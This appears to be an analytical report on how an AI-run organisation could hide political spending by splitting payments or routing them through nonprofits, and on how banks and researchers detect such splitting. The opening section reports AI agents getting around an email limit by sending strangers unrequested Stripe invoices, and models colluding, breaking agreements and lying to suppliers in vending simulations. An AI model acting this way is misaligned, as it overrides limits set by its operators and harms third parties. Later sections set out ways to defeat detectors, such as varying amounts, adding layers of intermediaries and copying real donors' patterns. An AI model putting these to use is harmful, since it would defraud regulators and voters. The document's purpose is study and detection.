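The closest parallel to avoiding a threshold comes from Bottleneck Labs' test of seven models. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 offered paid reviews of software code and sent so many emails that its providers blocked it. It then noticed that the payment company Stripe emails customers whenever a business invoices them, and that these messages didn't count towards its email limit. So it sent strangers 50 invoices, worth $12,350, for work they hadn't ordered. In its recorded reasoning, the model considered whether this was too aggressive and decided it was "a legitimate sales action". Grok 4.5 did the same thing for $81. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and cancelled the invoices.

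Nobody had told either model to evade a limit, but each treated the limit as an obstacle to its goal and found a way around it. A model could plausibly treat a $200 reporting threshold the same way. The invoices were discovered quickly because the strangers complained, but a campaign that receives $200 has much less reason to do so.

AI models have also deliberately deceived others in simulated competition. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test in which three models ran rival vending machines and could email one another under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements and lied to suppliers. In other simulations, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, according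 to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. The models may have behaved differently because they could tell no real customers were involved.

Models can also break a law without noticing. In Anthropic's office shop, Claude and the AI "CEO" that supervised it were ready to agree to buy onions at a price fixed months ahead, until a staff member told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. The supervisor ran on the same model and was prone to many of the same mistakes. An organization that uses one AI agent to check another's political payments could have the same problem.

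### One nonprofit instead of thousands of payers

In American federal politics, a spender may be able to hide behind a single nonprofit instead of splitting its money among many payers. A super PAC has to name the nonprofit that gives it money, but the nonprofit generally doesn't have to name its own donors.

A complaint about the 2026 Senate race in Alaska shows how simple this can be. According to *FEC should investigate Alaska nonprofit and super PAC's apparent straw donor scheme*, by the Washington watchdog group CREW, a nonprofit called Alaska Headwaters gave $1.4 million to Forward Alaska, a super PAC supporting the Democratic candidate, Mary Peltola, ten days after the nonprofit was incorporated. Over the next six weeks it contributed another $777,915, some of it as "strategy consulting". CREW found no activity that could explain how the nonprofit had raised so much money in ten days,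 and the nonprofit's website appeared to block search engines. In November 2026, CREW asked the FEC to investigate its unproven allegation that Alaska Headwaters was a straw donor.

A spender would need 10,890 payers to hide the same $2.18 million by splitting it under the $200 threshold. At $100 each, they would cost about $1.1 million. A single nonprofit might cost a few thousand dollars in fees and legal advice. Even if it cost $10,000, the overhead would be less than half a percent and would shrink as the sum grew. With splitting, the overhead stays at c/T however large the sum.

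For larger sums, splitting is far less practical than giving through a nonprofit. Political Wire's *New Democratic Dark-Money Group Draws Scrutiny* (2026), quoting the New York Times, describes a nonprofit that gave at least $26 million to a cluster of Democratic super PACs within weeks of its creation. Splitting $26 million into gifts of $200 would take 130,000 payers. Political Wire's *Dark Money and Sly Tricks Were Everywhere* (2026) cites the Times's finding that such nonprofits routinely appear near the end of a campaign and write "seven- or eight-figure checks".

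A spender who needs secrecy only until election day has another cheap option, which is to use a super PAC that starts spending shortly before the vote. The group can avoid naming its donors until afterwards because its first full report isn't due until then. Campaign Legal Center's *"Pop-up" Super PACs Game the System to Leave Voters in the Dark* counted 65 of these groups in the 2026 elections, which spent about $80 million in total, an average of $1.2 million each. One of them, Lead Left, spent over $3.1 million supporting far-left candidates in two Democratic primaries. A report filed after the votes showed that all its money had come from a Republican-aligned committee.

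None of this requires AI. An AI-run organization trying to influence an American federal election would have little reason to create thousands of payers if it cared only about keeping its name out of the reports.

### When splitting would still be worth the trouble

A single large payment keeps the donor's name secret but reveals almost everything else. Forward Alaska's quarterly report showed that all the money it raised in August and September came from Alaska Headwaters. Shaw's *Pop-Up Dark Money Group Funnels Millions Into Super PAC Backing Peltola* (2026) reported this on the news site Sludge on October 15, the day of the filing and nearly three weeks before the election. Voters could see that somebody was spending millions while hiding their identity, and CREW knew which two organizations to complain about. The $26 million nonprofit also drew a complaint.

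If the money had arrived as 10,890 unlisted gifts, the report would have shown only a large total from small donors, which might have looked like popular support. Splitting can hide that a big donor exists, as well as who it is, and an organization trying to influence its own regulators might value that highly.

Let D be the extra loss a spender expects from the attention a single conspicuous payer would attract, after allowing for the risk that someone exposes the split payments instead. Splitting is worthwhile only if D is greater than the cost of the payers, c × S/T, minus the cost of the nonprofit. For the Alaska sum, if each payer costs $100 and the nonprofit costs $10,000, D would have to exceed about $1.08 million under a $200 threshold. Under a $10,000 threshold, the spender would need only 218 payers, costing $21,800, so D would have to exceed just $11,800.

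For many donors D is probably small. CREW filed its complaint after the election, and these cases move slowly. When another group filed a complaint about the same Senate race in September, Ruskin (2026), in *New campaign complaint alleges Petersburg Dan Sullivan is getting undue help*, warned readers not to expect a quick resolution. CREW had also complained about a company that gave $175,000 the day after it was created in 2018, and about a nonprofit that gave $1.6 million two weeks after it was created in 2024, but those complaints evidently didn't end the practice. D could be very large, though, for a company that depends on a government licence or contract, since it might lose that business over even an unproven link to secret payments.

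The nonprofit route also has limits. The ban on corporate gifts to federal candidates covers incorporated nonprofits, so a spender who wants to put money in a candidate's own account needs individual donors. Software can't create individual donors by registering them with a state, so it would have to use stolen or invented identities or persuade real people to lend their names.

Splitting across companies is more attractive where the law treats money passed through an intermediary as coming from its original source but sets a high reporting threshold for each donor. Under the Munich court's test, a newly formed association with no money of its own would offer little protection in Germany. But someone who already controls 100 profitable companies could have them give a party a combined €1 million a year from their own earnings, with almost no overhead.

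## How do banks and researchers detect split payments?

Banks look for split payments mainly with simple rules that add up a customer's payments over several days. Researchers have developed two other methods. One tests whether unusually many payments fall just below a threshold. The other maps who pays whom to find money that leaves one account, passes through several others and comes together again. These methods can catch careless splitting, but they do much worse against someone who varies the amounts, uses ordinary people's accounts or spreads the payments across several banks.

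### Adding up payments over a moving window

A moving window is a fixed period that ends with the latest payment. If the window is seven days long, the total on day t is

W(t) = the sum of all the customer's payments from day t − 6 to day t

The bank's software recalculates this total after every payment and raises an alert if the total passes a limit. An employee then reviews the alert and either dismisses it or reports the customer.

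Suppose a customer deposits $4,000 in cash on a Friday and again on the following Monday and Wednesday. Each day's total is well below $10,000, and a weekly total that resets each Monday would reach only $8,000. The seven days ending on Wednesday include all three deposits, or $12,000.

American regulators expect banks to track customers' cash transactions over more than one day. In a 2006 penalty against Foster Bank, FinCEN criticized a log of large cash transactions because managers couldn't use it to add up a customer's activity over several days, according to training slides by the accounting firm CliftonLarsonAllen (2018). The FFIEC manual suggests that bank examiners put transactions in a spreadsheet and sort them by branch, teller or taxpayer number. Sorting by taxpayer number would group deposits that one customer made at several branches.

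A moving total also flags many innocent customers. A shop that deposits $1,500 a day puts $10,500 into the bank every week and would trigger the example rule every time. A longer window would catch slower splitting but would also flag smaller shops. A bank can reduce alerts by adding a second condition, such as at least three deposits of between $8,000 and $10,000 in the same window. The rule would then flag someone who repeatedly deposited $9,500 but not the shop.

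Banks keep the details of their detection rules secret. *Detecting Complex Money Laundering Patterns with Incremental and Distributed Graph Modeling* (Tariq, Kaja and Hassani, 2026) mentions rules that look for many deposits of round amounts, or for trading companies that quickly send several payments to high-risk countries. The researchers, two of whom work at the Dutch companies ING and Adyen, leave out exact definitions because launderers could use them to avoid detection. Banks also set confidential thresholds below the public reporting threshold.

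Keeping a rule secret doesn't help much if it adds up the wrong payments. Many rules total what one account pays another, as Deprez, Baesens and colleagues explain in *GARG-AML Against Smurfing* (2025). Smurfing takes advantage of this by spreading money across several accounts. If A sends money to B, C and D, the software checks A's payments to each of them separately and may never calculate the overall total.

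Reviewing the alerts takes a lot of work, and at many banks as many as 95 percent of them may be false positives, according to reports cited in *Project Hertha*, a joint study by the Bank of England and the Bank for International Settlements' Innovation Hub. Much of the research on detection therefore aims to give staff fewer and better alerts, as well as to find more crime.

### Measuring an excess below the threshold

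Bunching tests look at many customers' payments together. An analyst sorts the payments into narrow bands by size and fits a smooth curve to the bands well away from the threshold. The curve gives an estimate of how many payments would fall near the threshold if nobody were trying to avoid it. The excess mass is the difference between the real and expected numbers in the bands just below:

E = Σ (nᵢ − n̂ᵢ)

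Here nᵢ is the number of payments observed in band i, n̂ᵢ is the number expected from the curve, and Σ means adding up the differences over all the bands just below the threshold.

Suppose the curve predicts 400 payments between $9,000 and $10,000, and the bank finds 520. If the payments are independent, the count should follow a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of the expected count. The square root of 400 is 20, so the excess of 120 payments is six standard deviations. Chance alone would produce a count that high less than once in 100 million tries.

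That figure is right only if the 400 is exact, but the 400 is an estimate. If the curve has a standard error of 30 payments, the combined standard deviation is √(20² + 30²), or about 36, and the excess is only 3.3 standard deviations. People also like round numbers, so a popular amount such as $9,500 can create a small bump unrelated to the threshold.

A bunching test can show that people are avoiding a threshold, but even a very clear excess doesn't identify the payments responsible. About 400 of the 520 payments are ordinary, so if the bank investigated all 520, roughly 77 percent would be false positives. Staff need other evidence to find out who is avoiding the threshold.

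The signal weakens as the splitter uses a wider range of amounts. In the example, 120 extra payments average about $9,500 and total $1.14 million. The table shows what happens if someone moves the same sum in amounts spread evenly over a wider range. It assumes that smaller payments are more common, as they usually are.

| Range of split payments | Split payments needed | Ordinary payments in that range | Excess in standard deviations |
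|---|---|---|---|
| $9,000 to $10,000 | 120 | 400 | 6.0 |
| $5,000 to $10,000 | 152 | 4,000 | 2.4 |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | 207 | 20,000 | 1.5 |

An excess of 1.5 standard deviations can easily occur by chance. The analyst also needs to fit the curve to a range of payments below the threshold that the splitter hasn't touched. If split payments appear everywhere, the analyst will count them as part of the normal pattern.

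### A Danish bank checks whether its thresholds have leaked

Jensen and colleagues used a bunching test to check whether launderers knew the confidential thresholds of Spar Nord, a Danish bank with about 440,000 clients. Employees at other banks have helped criminals launder money, and an employee could also leak the thresholds. The researchers studied about 50,000 type A and 250,000 type B transactions from 2019, but didn't disclose what the two types were, to protect the bank.

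The researchers converted the amounts to logarithms, which makes the distribution of payments closer to a normal bell curve. They then fitted a curve to the payments away from the threshold and calculated

ζ = Σ below (nᵢ − n̂ᵢ) + Σ above (n̂ᵢ − nᵢ)

In this formula, nᵢ and n̂ᵢ are shares of all transactions, not counts. The second part measures payments missing just above the threshold. If the threshold is 10,000 kroner and someone replaces a payment of 15,000 with two of 7,500, one payment disappears above the threshold and two appear below it. Both changes increase ζ. To allow for chance, the researchers recalculated ζ on 10,000 random resamples of the data and counted the result as evidence of smurfing only if at least 95 percent of the estimates were above zero.

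Researchers first tried the method on simulated data with planted split payments. When they split 0.5 percent of the transactions, every version of the test detected the splitting. When they split only 0.1 percent, no version detected it in a set of 50,000 transactions, but two of the three versions did in a set of 250,000.

The bank's real data showed no sign of smurfing. For type B, the estimates of ζ ranged from −0.46 to 0.12 percent, and none was significantly above zero. For type A, they were −0.97 and −3.22 percent, meaning that payments were less concentrated below the threshold than the curve predicted. Smurfing would have the opposite effect, so the curve probably fitted the real payments less well than the simulated ones. An error of 3 percent could easily hide smurfing that affected 0.5 percent of transactions, which makes the type B result more convincing.

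Spar Nord dropped the type A threshold sometime in 2020 or 2021, which allowed a second test. If launderers had been keeping their payments below the threshold, they could now make larger ones. Jensen and colleagues compared payments from the last month of the threshold with those from the same month a year later. They used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest difference between the two periods in the share of payments below any given amount. A difference as large as the one they found would arise by chance about 26 percent of the time, so they again had no evidence of smurfing. Using two months of data gave almost the same answer. Longer periods did show a difference, but they included a Covid lockdown, which had changed how people spent money.

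This second test would probably miss smurfing on a small scale. At the 2019 rate, there are only about 4,000 type A transactions a month. With two samples of that size, the distributions must differ by about three percentage points at some amount for the difference to be statistically significant. Launderers who knew the old threshold might also not have heard that the bank dropped it.

Given the study's results, it is unlikely that many of Spar Nord's customers were exploiting a leaked type B threshold. But a few may have been, or launderers may have known the thresholds and kept well below them.

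The Colombian purchasing data described earlier gave a much clearer result. The limit there was public, officials estimated the value of each purchase themselves, and thousands of them had the same reason to stay below it. Spar Nord's thresholds were secret, and few of its customers had any reason to avoid them. Political reporting thresholds are public, like the Colombian limit.

### Mapping one source, many intermediaries and one destination

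Network methods start by mapping each account as a point and linking any two accounts with a payment between them. Smurfing often produces a scatter-gather pattern, in which one account sends money to several intermediaries that forward it to the same destination. In the reverse pattern, gather-scatter, many accounts pay into one, which then sends the money to many others. Gather-scatter is common in cryptocurrency laundering.

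GARG-AML, a method developed by Deprez and colleagues at Belgian and British universities, scores each account by how closely the transfers around it resemble smurfing. Suppose A sends money to B, C and D, and each of them forwards it to E. The software scores A in three steps.

1. It finds the accounts that have dealt directly with A, which are B, C and D. It then finds the accounts two links away, which here means only E. Together with A, these accounts make up A's second-order neighbourhood.
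2. It calculates what share of the possible links exists between the near accounts and the far ones, among the near accounts themselves, and among the far accounts themselves. In a pure smurfing scheme, every intermediary deals with the destination but none deals with another intermediary. The first share should therefore be high and the other two low.
3. It subtracts a weighted average of the two shares that should be low from the one that should be high.

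If there are n near accounts and k far accounts, and d stands for the share of possible links that exist, the formula is

score = d(between) − [n(n − 1) × d(near) + k(k − 1) × d(far)] / [n(n − 1) + k(k − 1)]

The score ranges from −1 to 1. For account A, all three possible links between the near accounts and E exist, so d(between) is 1. The near accounts don't deal with each other, so d(near) is 0. There is only one far account, so k(k − 1) is 0 and the last term drops out. The score is 1, a perfect match. If B also paid C, one of the three possible links among the near accounts would exist and the score would fall to 0.67.

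Deprez and colleagues also work through an ordinary account with three near accounts and six far ones. Six of the 18 possible links between the two groups exist (33 percent). Within the groups, one of the three possible links among the near accounts exists (33 percent), as do 6 of the 15 among the far accounts (40 percent). The score is 0.33 − (6 × 0.33 + 30 × 0.4) / 36, or about −0.06, which gives no reason for suspicion.

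An investigator can easily check this arithmetic, which helps a bank that must explain its suspicions. But the method ignores the size and timing of payments. An employer who pays three people who all pay the same electricity company has the same pattern as A. Each employee would also pay other businesses, and if each paid two shops that the others didn't use, the employer's score would drop to 0.43. But A's score would also drop to 0.43 if B, C and D were real people who bought groceries from their accounts. The method therefore works best on accounts that do little except pass money along.

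Large businesses cause another difficulty, because a supermarket can link thousands of otherwise unrelated customers. To keep the calculation manageable, the software first divides the network into closely connected communities and deletes the links between them. In one test dataset, this step deleted about a third of all laundering payments but only 4 percent of those in scatter-gather patterns.

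### How well GARG-AML works

Banks can't publish their customers' transactions, so Deprez and colleagues generated 66 artificial networks, each with between 100 and 100,000 accounts, and planted smurfing schemes in them. On average, 53 percent of the ten highest-scoring accounts in each network belonged to a planted scheme. The figure rose to 98 percent when they trained a decision tree, a simple machine-learning model, to use the scores of neighbouring accounts as well.

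Those results overstate how well the method works, because in the smallest networks between 40 and 74 percent of all accounts belonged to a planted scheme. The method was also much worse at finding split payments hidden among normal activity. Accounts in schemes that used existing customers, who also had ordinary transactions, took up only 3 percent of the top ten places, compared with 33 percent for accounts in schemes cut off from the rest of the network. Even with the decision tree, the accounts in schemes that used existing customers took up just 34 percent.

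The researchers also used two larger datasets from an IBM simulator that imitates people, companies and banks. The smaller has 515,080 accounts and about 5 million transactions, 0.1 percent of them laundering. The larger has about 2 million accounts and 176 million transactions, 0.06 percent of them laundering. An account counts as a launderer if more than 10 percent of its transactions were laundering. The table shows how many launderers were among the 1,000 accounts that each method ranked as most suspicious.

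| Method | Smaller dataset | Larger dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing accounts at random | About 4 | About 2 |
| GARG-AML score alone | 16 | Fewer than 10 |
| GARG-AML with a decision tree | 175 | 38 |
| GraphSAGE with payment details | 717 | 480 |

GraphSAGE is a neural network that learns from accounts already known to be involved in laundering. In this test it also used information that GARG-AML does not, such as amounts and currencies. Its advantage was much smaller on scatter-gather schemes, the pattern GARG-AML was designed to find. In the smaller dataset, its top 1,000 for these schemes included 153 launderers, compared with 122 for GARG-AML with a decision tree.

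The best method therefore depends on how many confirmed cases a bank has. GraphSAGE and the decision tree both need such cases to learn from, and real banks have few. The basic GARG-AML score needs none, but a bank that relied on it alone would spend almost all its time investigating innocent customers.

### Newer methods and real bank data

Tariq, Kaja and Hassani's method, called ReDiRect, also works without confirmed cases. It builds a small group of closely connected accounts around every account and looks for groups that are statistically unusual. The strength of the link between a sender s and a recipient r is

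weight = (amount s sent r) / (everything s sent) + (amount s sent r) / (everything r received)

This formula makes it harder to hide a payment by sending it to a busy account. Suppose a smurf's only payment is $9,000 to a company that receives $9 million in total. The payment is 0.1 percent of the company's receipts but 100 percent of the smurf's payments. The weight is therefore still above 1, and the two accounts are likely to end up in the same group.

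Tariq and colleagues had access to transactions at large European banks but chose not to publish results based on them. Instead, they used a public dataset of 385,100 accounts from Libra Internet Bank, 600 of which were marked as suspicious. The 1 percent of accounts that ReDiRect ranked highest included 79 percent of those 600. This helps narrow a search, but about seven out of eight of the 3,851 accounts in that group were not marked as suspicious. An older method did slightly better on this measure, finding 82 percent.

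ReDiRect's more practical gain was reducing investigators' work. Among the 385 highest-ranked accounts, a reviewer using another older method would have to look at an average of 103 connected accounts per case. The best version of ReDiRect reduced that to 17. The test can't show whether ReDiRect finds laundering that the bank missed, because the marks come from the bank's own alerts and reports.

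*Extracting Money Laundering Transactions from Quasi-Temporal Graph Representation* (Tariq and Hassani, 2026), by two of the same researchers, describes a model trained on known cases of laundering. Among other things, the model follows money from an account through up to five further payments and measures how much of it each one carries forward. It found 70 percent of the laundering in one set of IBM data, where about one transaction in 800 was laundering, but only 26 percent in another, where the rate was about one in 1,750. Rarity probably makes laundering hard to find in real data too, because models have few examples to learn from and far more innocent transactions to confuse with them.

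*An Interpretable Approach to Money Laundering Detection in Transaction Graphs* (2026) describes a method that uses the timing and amounts of transactions, which GARG-AML leaves out. The method searches public cryptocurrency records for accounts that receive funds and quickly forward them. Each match must meet explicit conditions on the type of asset, the amounts and the delay, so an investigator can see exactly why an account matched. An intermediary who waited long enough before forwarding the money would presumably not meet the timing condition.

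### What a single bank can't see

Detecting a scatter-gather scheme requires seeing both halves of it. If A banks with one company and B, C and D with three others, A's bank sees the money leave but not where it goes next. Deprez and colleagues measured this effect in the smaller IBM dataset. On average, the largest simulated bank could see only 7 percent of the accounts that should have been in its customers' second-order neighbourhoods, and its GARG-AML scores were not reliably useful. The 50 largest banks together could see 42 percent. Their combined scores did better than chance in some tests, but the results were still modest.

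Electronic payment systems carry transfers between banks, so their operators can see connections that individual banks miss. Project Hertha tested whether this could help detect money laundering. It generated a year of artificial British payments, with 1.8 million accounts at eight banks and 308 million transactions, and planted 2,000 laundering schemes of ten types. The payment system's operator could see only the time, amount and purpose of each transfer and a code for each account. The banks had much more information, but only about their own customers.

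The banks and the payment system each flagged the 1 percent of accounts they considered most suspicious. Working alone, the banks found 44 percent of the illicit accounts and the payment system found 39 percent. When the banks added the payment system's risk scores to their own models, they found 49 percent, a relative gain of 12 percent. Even with those scores, roughly half of the accounts they flagged were innocent, since about 1 percent of all accounts were illicit.

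Pooling helped most with schemes that used many accounts at different banks, and doubled accuracy for some of them. It did little or nothing for schemes that used few accounts or mixed several payment methods, such as cash and transfers.

BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora Phase 2* summarizes an earlier test with a much bigger improvement. Using artificial data from 29 institutions in six countries, the test found that combining information detected three times as much money laundering and cut false positives by up to 80 percent. Hertha's gain may have been smaller partly because its banks already used machine-learning models as good as the payment system's. If so, sharing data might help a bank that relies on basic rules by more than Hertha's 12 percent, and a bank with a good model by less than Aurora's result suggests.

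Both projects used invented payments, and Hertha included no company accounts, so its results may not apply to someone who splits money among companies. Sharing real customer data also raises legal and privacy problems. Tariq and colleagues think technologies for analysing encrypted data aren't yet mature enough for banks to use on a large scale. In July 2025 the BIS Innovation Hub was starting a new phase of Aurora meant to test the idea in real institutions.

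### When launderers change their methods

None of these experiments included a launderer who studied the detector and changed tactics in response. The Spar Nord study came closest by looking for signs that launderers had adapted to a secret threshold.

Project Hertha measured how detection suffers when a scheme is new. The researchers hid three of the ten types of scheme from the models during training. Banks working alone found 52 percent of the accounts in familiar schemes but only 33 percent of those in unfamiliar ones. With the payment system's help, the figures rose to 57 and 41 percent. This help made the most difference for unfamiliar schemes, with a relative gain of 26 percent, but it didn't make up for the lack of training examples.

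Flagging unusual accounts without using past cases worked far worse. When the researchers tried this on the payment system's data, they found only 5 percent of the accounts in unfamiliar schemes, while models trained on the other seven types found 31 percent. Between 92 and 95 percent of the accounts flagged were false positives, because many honest people have unusual finances. A launderer who changes methods may leave some familiar traces, and past cases help a model recognize them.

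Launderers could also add another layer of intermediaries, so that B, C and D pay a second group of smurfs before the money reaches E. GARG-AML searches only two links out from each account, so it would not connect A with E. Deprez and colleagues argue that extra layers are unattractive because every smurf takes a fee and might keep the money. That argument depends on the intermediaries being people. If they were companies run by the same software, another layer would add registration and banking costs but little extra risk of theft.

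## Which patterns would reveal one controller behind many political payers?

The strongest signs of a common controller are that many payers get their money from one source and that their gifts add up to substantial support for the same politicians. Matching amounts, dates and wording are more visible, but software can easily vary them. Controlled payers are so rare that even an accurate test would flag far more innocent payers than controlled ones.

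### Who can see which signs

In American federal elections, the public can see more small gifts than the $200 threshold suggests. Bouton, Cagé and colleagues (2022), in *Small Campaign Donors*, collected all 340 million individual contributions in FEC reports from 2005 to 2020. In the 2020 election cycle, 87 percent of the reported contributions went through ActBlue or WinRed, and most of those would have stayed out of the records if the donors had paid the campaigns directly. The data covered 92 percent of the money candidates received.

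*Hidden Donors* points out that gifts sent directly to a campaign can still stay hidden, including the first few from a larger donor. Entries can also arrive late. According to the Center for Public Integrity, ActBlue released six months of donations at once in one presidential primary campaign.

The public records don't show which account paid for a gift. The platform has records of which card the donor used, and the bank has records of where the money in the account came from. A regulator can demand both sets of records, but it needs a reason first.

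| Sign | Who can see it | How hard it is to remove |
|---|---|---|
| Amounts near a threshold | Platform and bank; the public if the gift is listed | Very easy, although smaller gifts require more payers |
| Matching dates | Platform and bank; the public if the gift is listed | Easy, although the money must arrive in time to be useful |
| Similar wording or software behaviour | Platform and AI provider; the public sees only published text | Easy for wording, harder for everything the software does |
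| Shared address, agent, treasurer or vendor | Public registers, regulator and bank | Possible, but separate people and services cost money |
| No other activity | Bank and tax authority; the public sees some of it | Expensive, because each payer needs a convincing history |
| Same recipients | Platform; the public if the gifts are listed | Possible only by spending money on other recipients |
| Common source of money | Banks, and a regulator with their records | Hard: intermediaries can obscure the source but not remove it |

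A controller can change the dates, amounts and wording of the payments and still get the money to the politician. It can also disguise the source of the money and the people it helps, but it can't do without them because they are tied to the scheme's purpose.

### Amounts and digits

Small political donations are normal. *Blameocracy* (2025), a study of political rhetoric, uses a sample of about 40.1 million donations to 733 American politicians. The median donation was $15 and 90 percent were below $95, so a controller who sent $15 at a time would look like a typical donor.

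Amounts just below a threshold are more informative, but mostly about crowds. In Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño's Colombian data, the excess made up 86 percent of purchases in the last five percent below the limit for the quick procedure, so the limit had influenced most of them. But about a quarter of the excess was exactly at the limit, which the law allows, and it came from many public bodies. A cluster like this shows that people know about a threshold, but not that one person is directing them.

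A controller with 40 payers would create a much smaller cluster. Forty gifts of $200 would not stand out among gifts from people who prefer round numbers or who, like some participants in La Raja's experiment, give less to protect their privacy.

Researchers have also looked for unusual digits in campaign records. In many large sets of numbers, 1 is the first digit about 30 percent of the time and 9 less than 5 percent of the time. This pattern, called Benford's law, gives the expected share of numbers that start with digit d as

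P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Benford's law tends to hold when numbers vary over several orders of magnitude. Invented figures rarely follow it, so auditors use it to look for false accounts.

Tam Cho and Gaines, in *Breaking the (Benford) Law* (2007), applied the test to federal campaign records from 1994 to 2004. They couldn't use ordinary donations because so many donors gave the legal maximum that one amount dominated the data. Instead, they used in-kind contributions (goods or services rather than money) from one political committee to another, which numbered roughly 8,000 to 11,000 per election cycle.

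The share of contributions whose amounts started with 9 rose from 3.2 percent in 1994 to 14.1 percent in 2004, compared with the 4.6 percent expected under Benford's law. Most of the increase came from contributions of $90 to $99. Tam Cho and Gaines didn't know why, but suggested bad record-keeping, new donation practices, a change in the law or fraud as possible causes. They stressed that they had not proved anything illegal. A single committee that repeatedly donated a service worth $95 could have produced much of the excess.

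*Evidence of Fraud in Brazil's Electoral Campaigns Via the Benford's Law* (2017) argues that Brazilian donations should follow Benford's law more closely. The legal maximum depended on each donor's income, so donors had no single limit to cluster at. But donors everywhere like round amounts such as 50 or 100, which can distort first digits without any fraud, so a digit test can't establish fraud, despite the paper's title.

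An AI-run organization could defeat this test by copying amounts from real donors. Tam Cho and Gaines expected the method to work well only until it became widely known.

### Timing

Machine-like schedules are common among honest donors. *Scalable Amortized Variational Inference for Non-Poisson Buy-'Til-You-Die Models* (2026), a study of predicting repeat purchases, examined 4.1 million people who gave to federal campaigns between January 2019 and election day in 2020. It identified each donor by name and ZIP code because the FEC gives donors no permanent number. Among the tenth of donors who gave most regularly, 82 percent of the gaps between gifts were exactly 7, 14, 30 or 31 days. Automatic recurring donations explain this pattern. The weekly transfers to Alice Weidel's party branch would not have stood out in such data.

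Some of these donors didn't mean to give repeatedly. In 2020 Donald Trump's donation page included a pre-checked box that made a one-time gift weekly. The campaign and the platform had to refund $122 million, according to Snopes' *Did the Trump Campaign Have To Issue Refunds for Recurring Donations?*, which cites the New York Times.

Nearly 30 percent of the 4.1 million donors also tended to give in bursts. The share of such donors reached 69 percent on ActBlue around Super Tuesday, when many states hold presidential primaries, and about 60 percent on WinRed in the week between a June 30 reporting deadline and the July 4 holiday. Campaigns send more appeals before such deadlines, so thousands of strangers give at the same time without coordinating.

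A controller could make its payments look like ordinary donations by setting up monthly gifts or waiting for the next big appeal. But it couldn't spread the payments out indefinitely, because money that arrives after election day is of little use to a candidate.

### Shared addresses and the D'Souza case

Straw donor schemes meant to get around contribution limits often leave clear traces in public filings. According to Inside Political Law, the organizer typically recruits family, employees or suppliers, who all give the maximum at about the same time. Several may list the same employer or address, and some have jobs that rarely pay enough for such large gifts. A simple computer search can find these combinations.

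It is less clear how many cases start with such a search. In 2014 federal prosecutors charged Dinesh D'Souza, a conservative author and filmmaker, who later pleaded guilty to using straw donors. The Justice Department attributed the indictment to "a routine review by the FBI of campaign filings with the FEC". Lawyers at Inside Political Law speculated that the case might be one of the earliest to come from automated analysis. They later wrote that this was unclear and that people still disagreed about how routine the review had been. If the FBI already had a tip or another reason to investigate D'Souza, the case is weak evidence that filings alone can expose a scheme.

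Campaigns could search one another's donor lists, but they rarely publicize what they find. Inside Political Law suggests they fear retaliation, because their own lists may also contain straw donors. That would help explain why prosecutors bring so few cases even though the records are public.

These schemes are visible largely because the gifts are large enough that campaigns list the donors. If each straw donor mailed the campaign a $200 check, there would be no listed names to compare.

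Companies have more details in common, but many are weak evidence of a single controller. One registered agent may accept legal papers for thousands of unrelated companies, and one professional treasurer may keep the books of many political committees. A shared detail is useful only if few others share it. For example, two companies that use the same private phone number are probably connected. Like the FEC's affiliation factors, such details are most convincing in combination.

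A careful controller can pay for a different agent, address and bookkeeper for each payer. Finding a different person to sign for each bank account is harder, for the same reasons that identity checks were expensive in the earlier cost estimates.

### One source of money behind thousands of accounts

The closest record of software running thousands of apparently separate accounts comes from cryptocurrency. New projects often give free tokens to early users in giveaways called airdrops. Since anyone can open many accounts, known as wallets or addresses, one person can claim the tokens thousands of times. Researchers call accounts that look separate but have one controller Sybils.

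Airdrops take place on blockchains, many of which publish every transfer, so anyone can trace an account's money. Only banks and people with legal access to their records can trace political payments made from ordinary bank accounts. Results from airdrops therefore show what an investigator could do with unusually complete data.

*Fighting Sybils in Airdrops* (Liu and Zhu, 2022) describes an early method that looks for accounts that receive tokens from one source and then use the same services in similar ways. Liu, Huang and colleagues, several of whom work for the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, built a more detailed version in *Detecting Sybil Addresses in Blockchain Airdrops* (2025). For each address, their software maps transfers up to two steps back and two steps forward. It then calculates 75 features from the amounts, dates and shape of the network.

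The most useful features included the times when an address first received money for transaction fees, made its first transaction and joined the promotion. Addresses with the same controller tended to do these things at about the same time. Many also formed a star, with one central address paying all the others. Addresses with a shared controller usually held just over the minimum balance needed to take part, which left the controller more money for other accounts.

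Liu and colleagues tested the method on 193,701 addresses, of which 23,240, or 12 percent, were Sybils. About 94 percent of the addresses it flagged were Sybils, and it found 92 percent of all Sybils. An existing commercial method, which looks for clusters of similar accounts, scored 80 and 82 percent on these two measures.

If these rates hold for the whole dataset, the method would catch about 21,300 Sybils and wrongly flag about 1,300 of the 170,461 other addresses, or 0.8 percent.

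The labels make the results less certain. Binance's staff first picked out suspicious addresses through clustering and manual analysis, and took back their rewards. An address counted as a Sybil if its owner didn't appeal or lost the appeal. Some innocent owners may not have bothered to appeal, and the software may have partly learned to imitate the staff's rules. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some features are specific to this dataset, so the method might do worse elsewhere.

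The promotion involved a token meant for customers who had passed Binance's identity check. If the labels are right, that check didn't stop operators from using many addresses.

### Confessions and bounties

LayerZero, a project that connects different blockchains, tried to get better labels by paying for them. Almost 6 million wallets had used its network by May 2024, when it announced its terms on its website in *Addressing Sybil Activity* (Mitch, 2024). Owners of Sybil wallets could confess within two weeks and keep 15 percent of their tokens. Owners whom LayerZero caught later would get nothing, and anyone who exposed them would receive 10 percent of the tokens those owners had expected.

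ForkLog reported that owners confessed to about 100,000 addresses, a rare collection of cases in which the controllers identified themselves. Some confessions may be false, because an honest user who feared being wrongly accused might also have confessed to save 15 percent.

LayerZero used the confessions to refine its criteria, and its list of suspects shrank from two million to 803,093, according to Invezz's *LayerZero flags over 800k sybil addresses in airdrop farming crackdown* (2024). Qureshi's *LayerZero Labs Identifies 800,000 Potential Sybil Addresses in Public List* notes that the shorter list was still preliminary and covered 13 percent of all eligible addresses. No independent count exists to show whether the roughly 60 percent of suspects dropped from the list were innocent or the new criteria missed more than a million Sybils.

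Users also complained that some people reporting others for the bounties knowingly submitted false information, and LayerZero's boss then proposed a deposit of about $60 for each report, according to ForkLog. A public reward for exposing political straw donors could also encourage false accusations, with more serious consequences for the people named.

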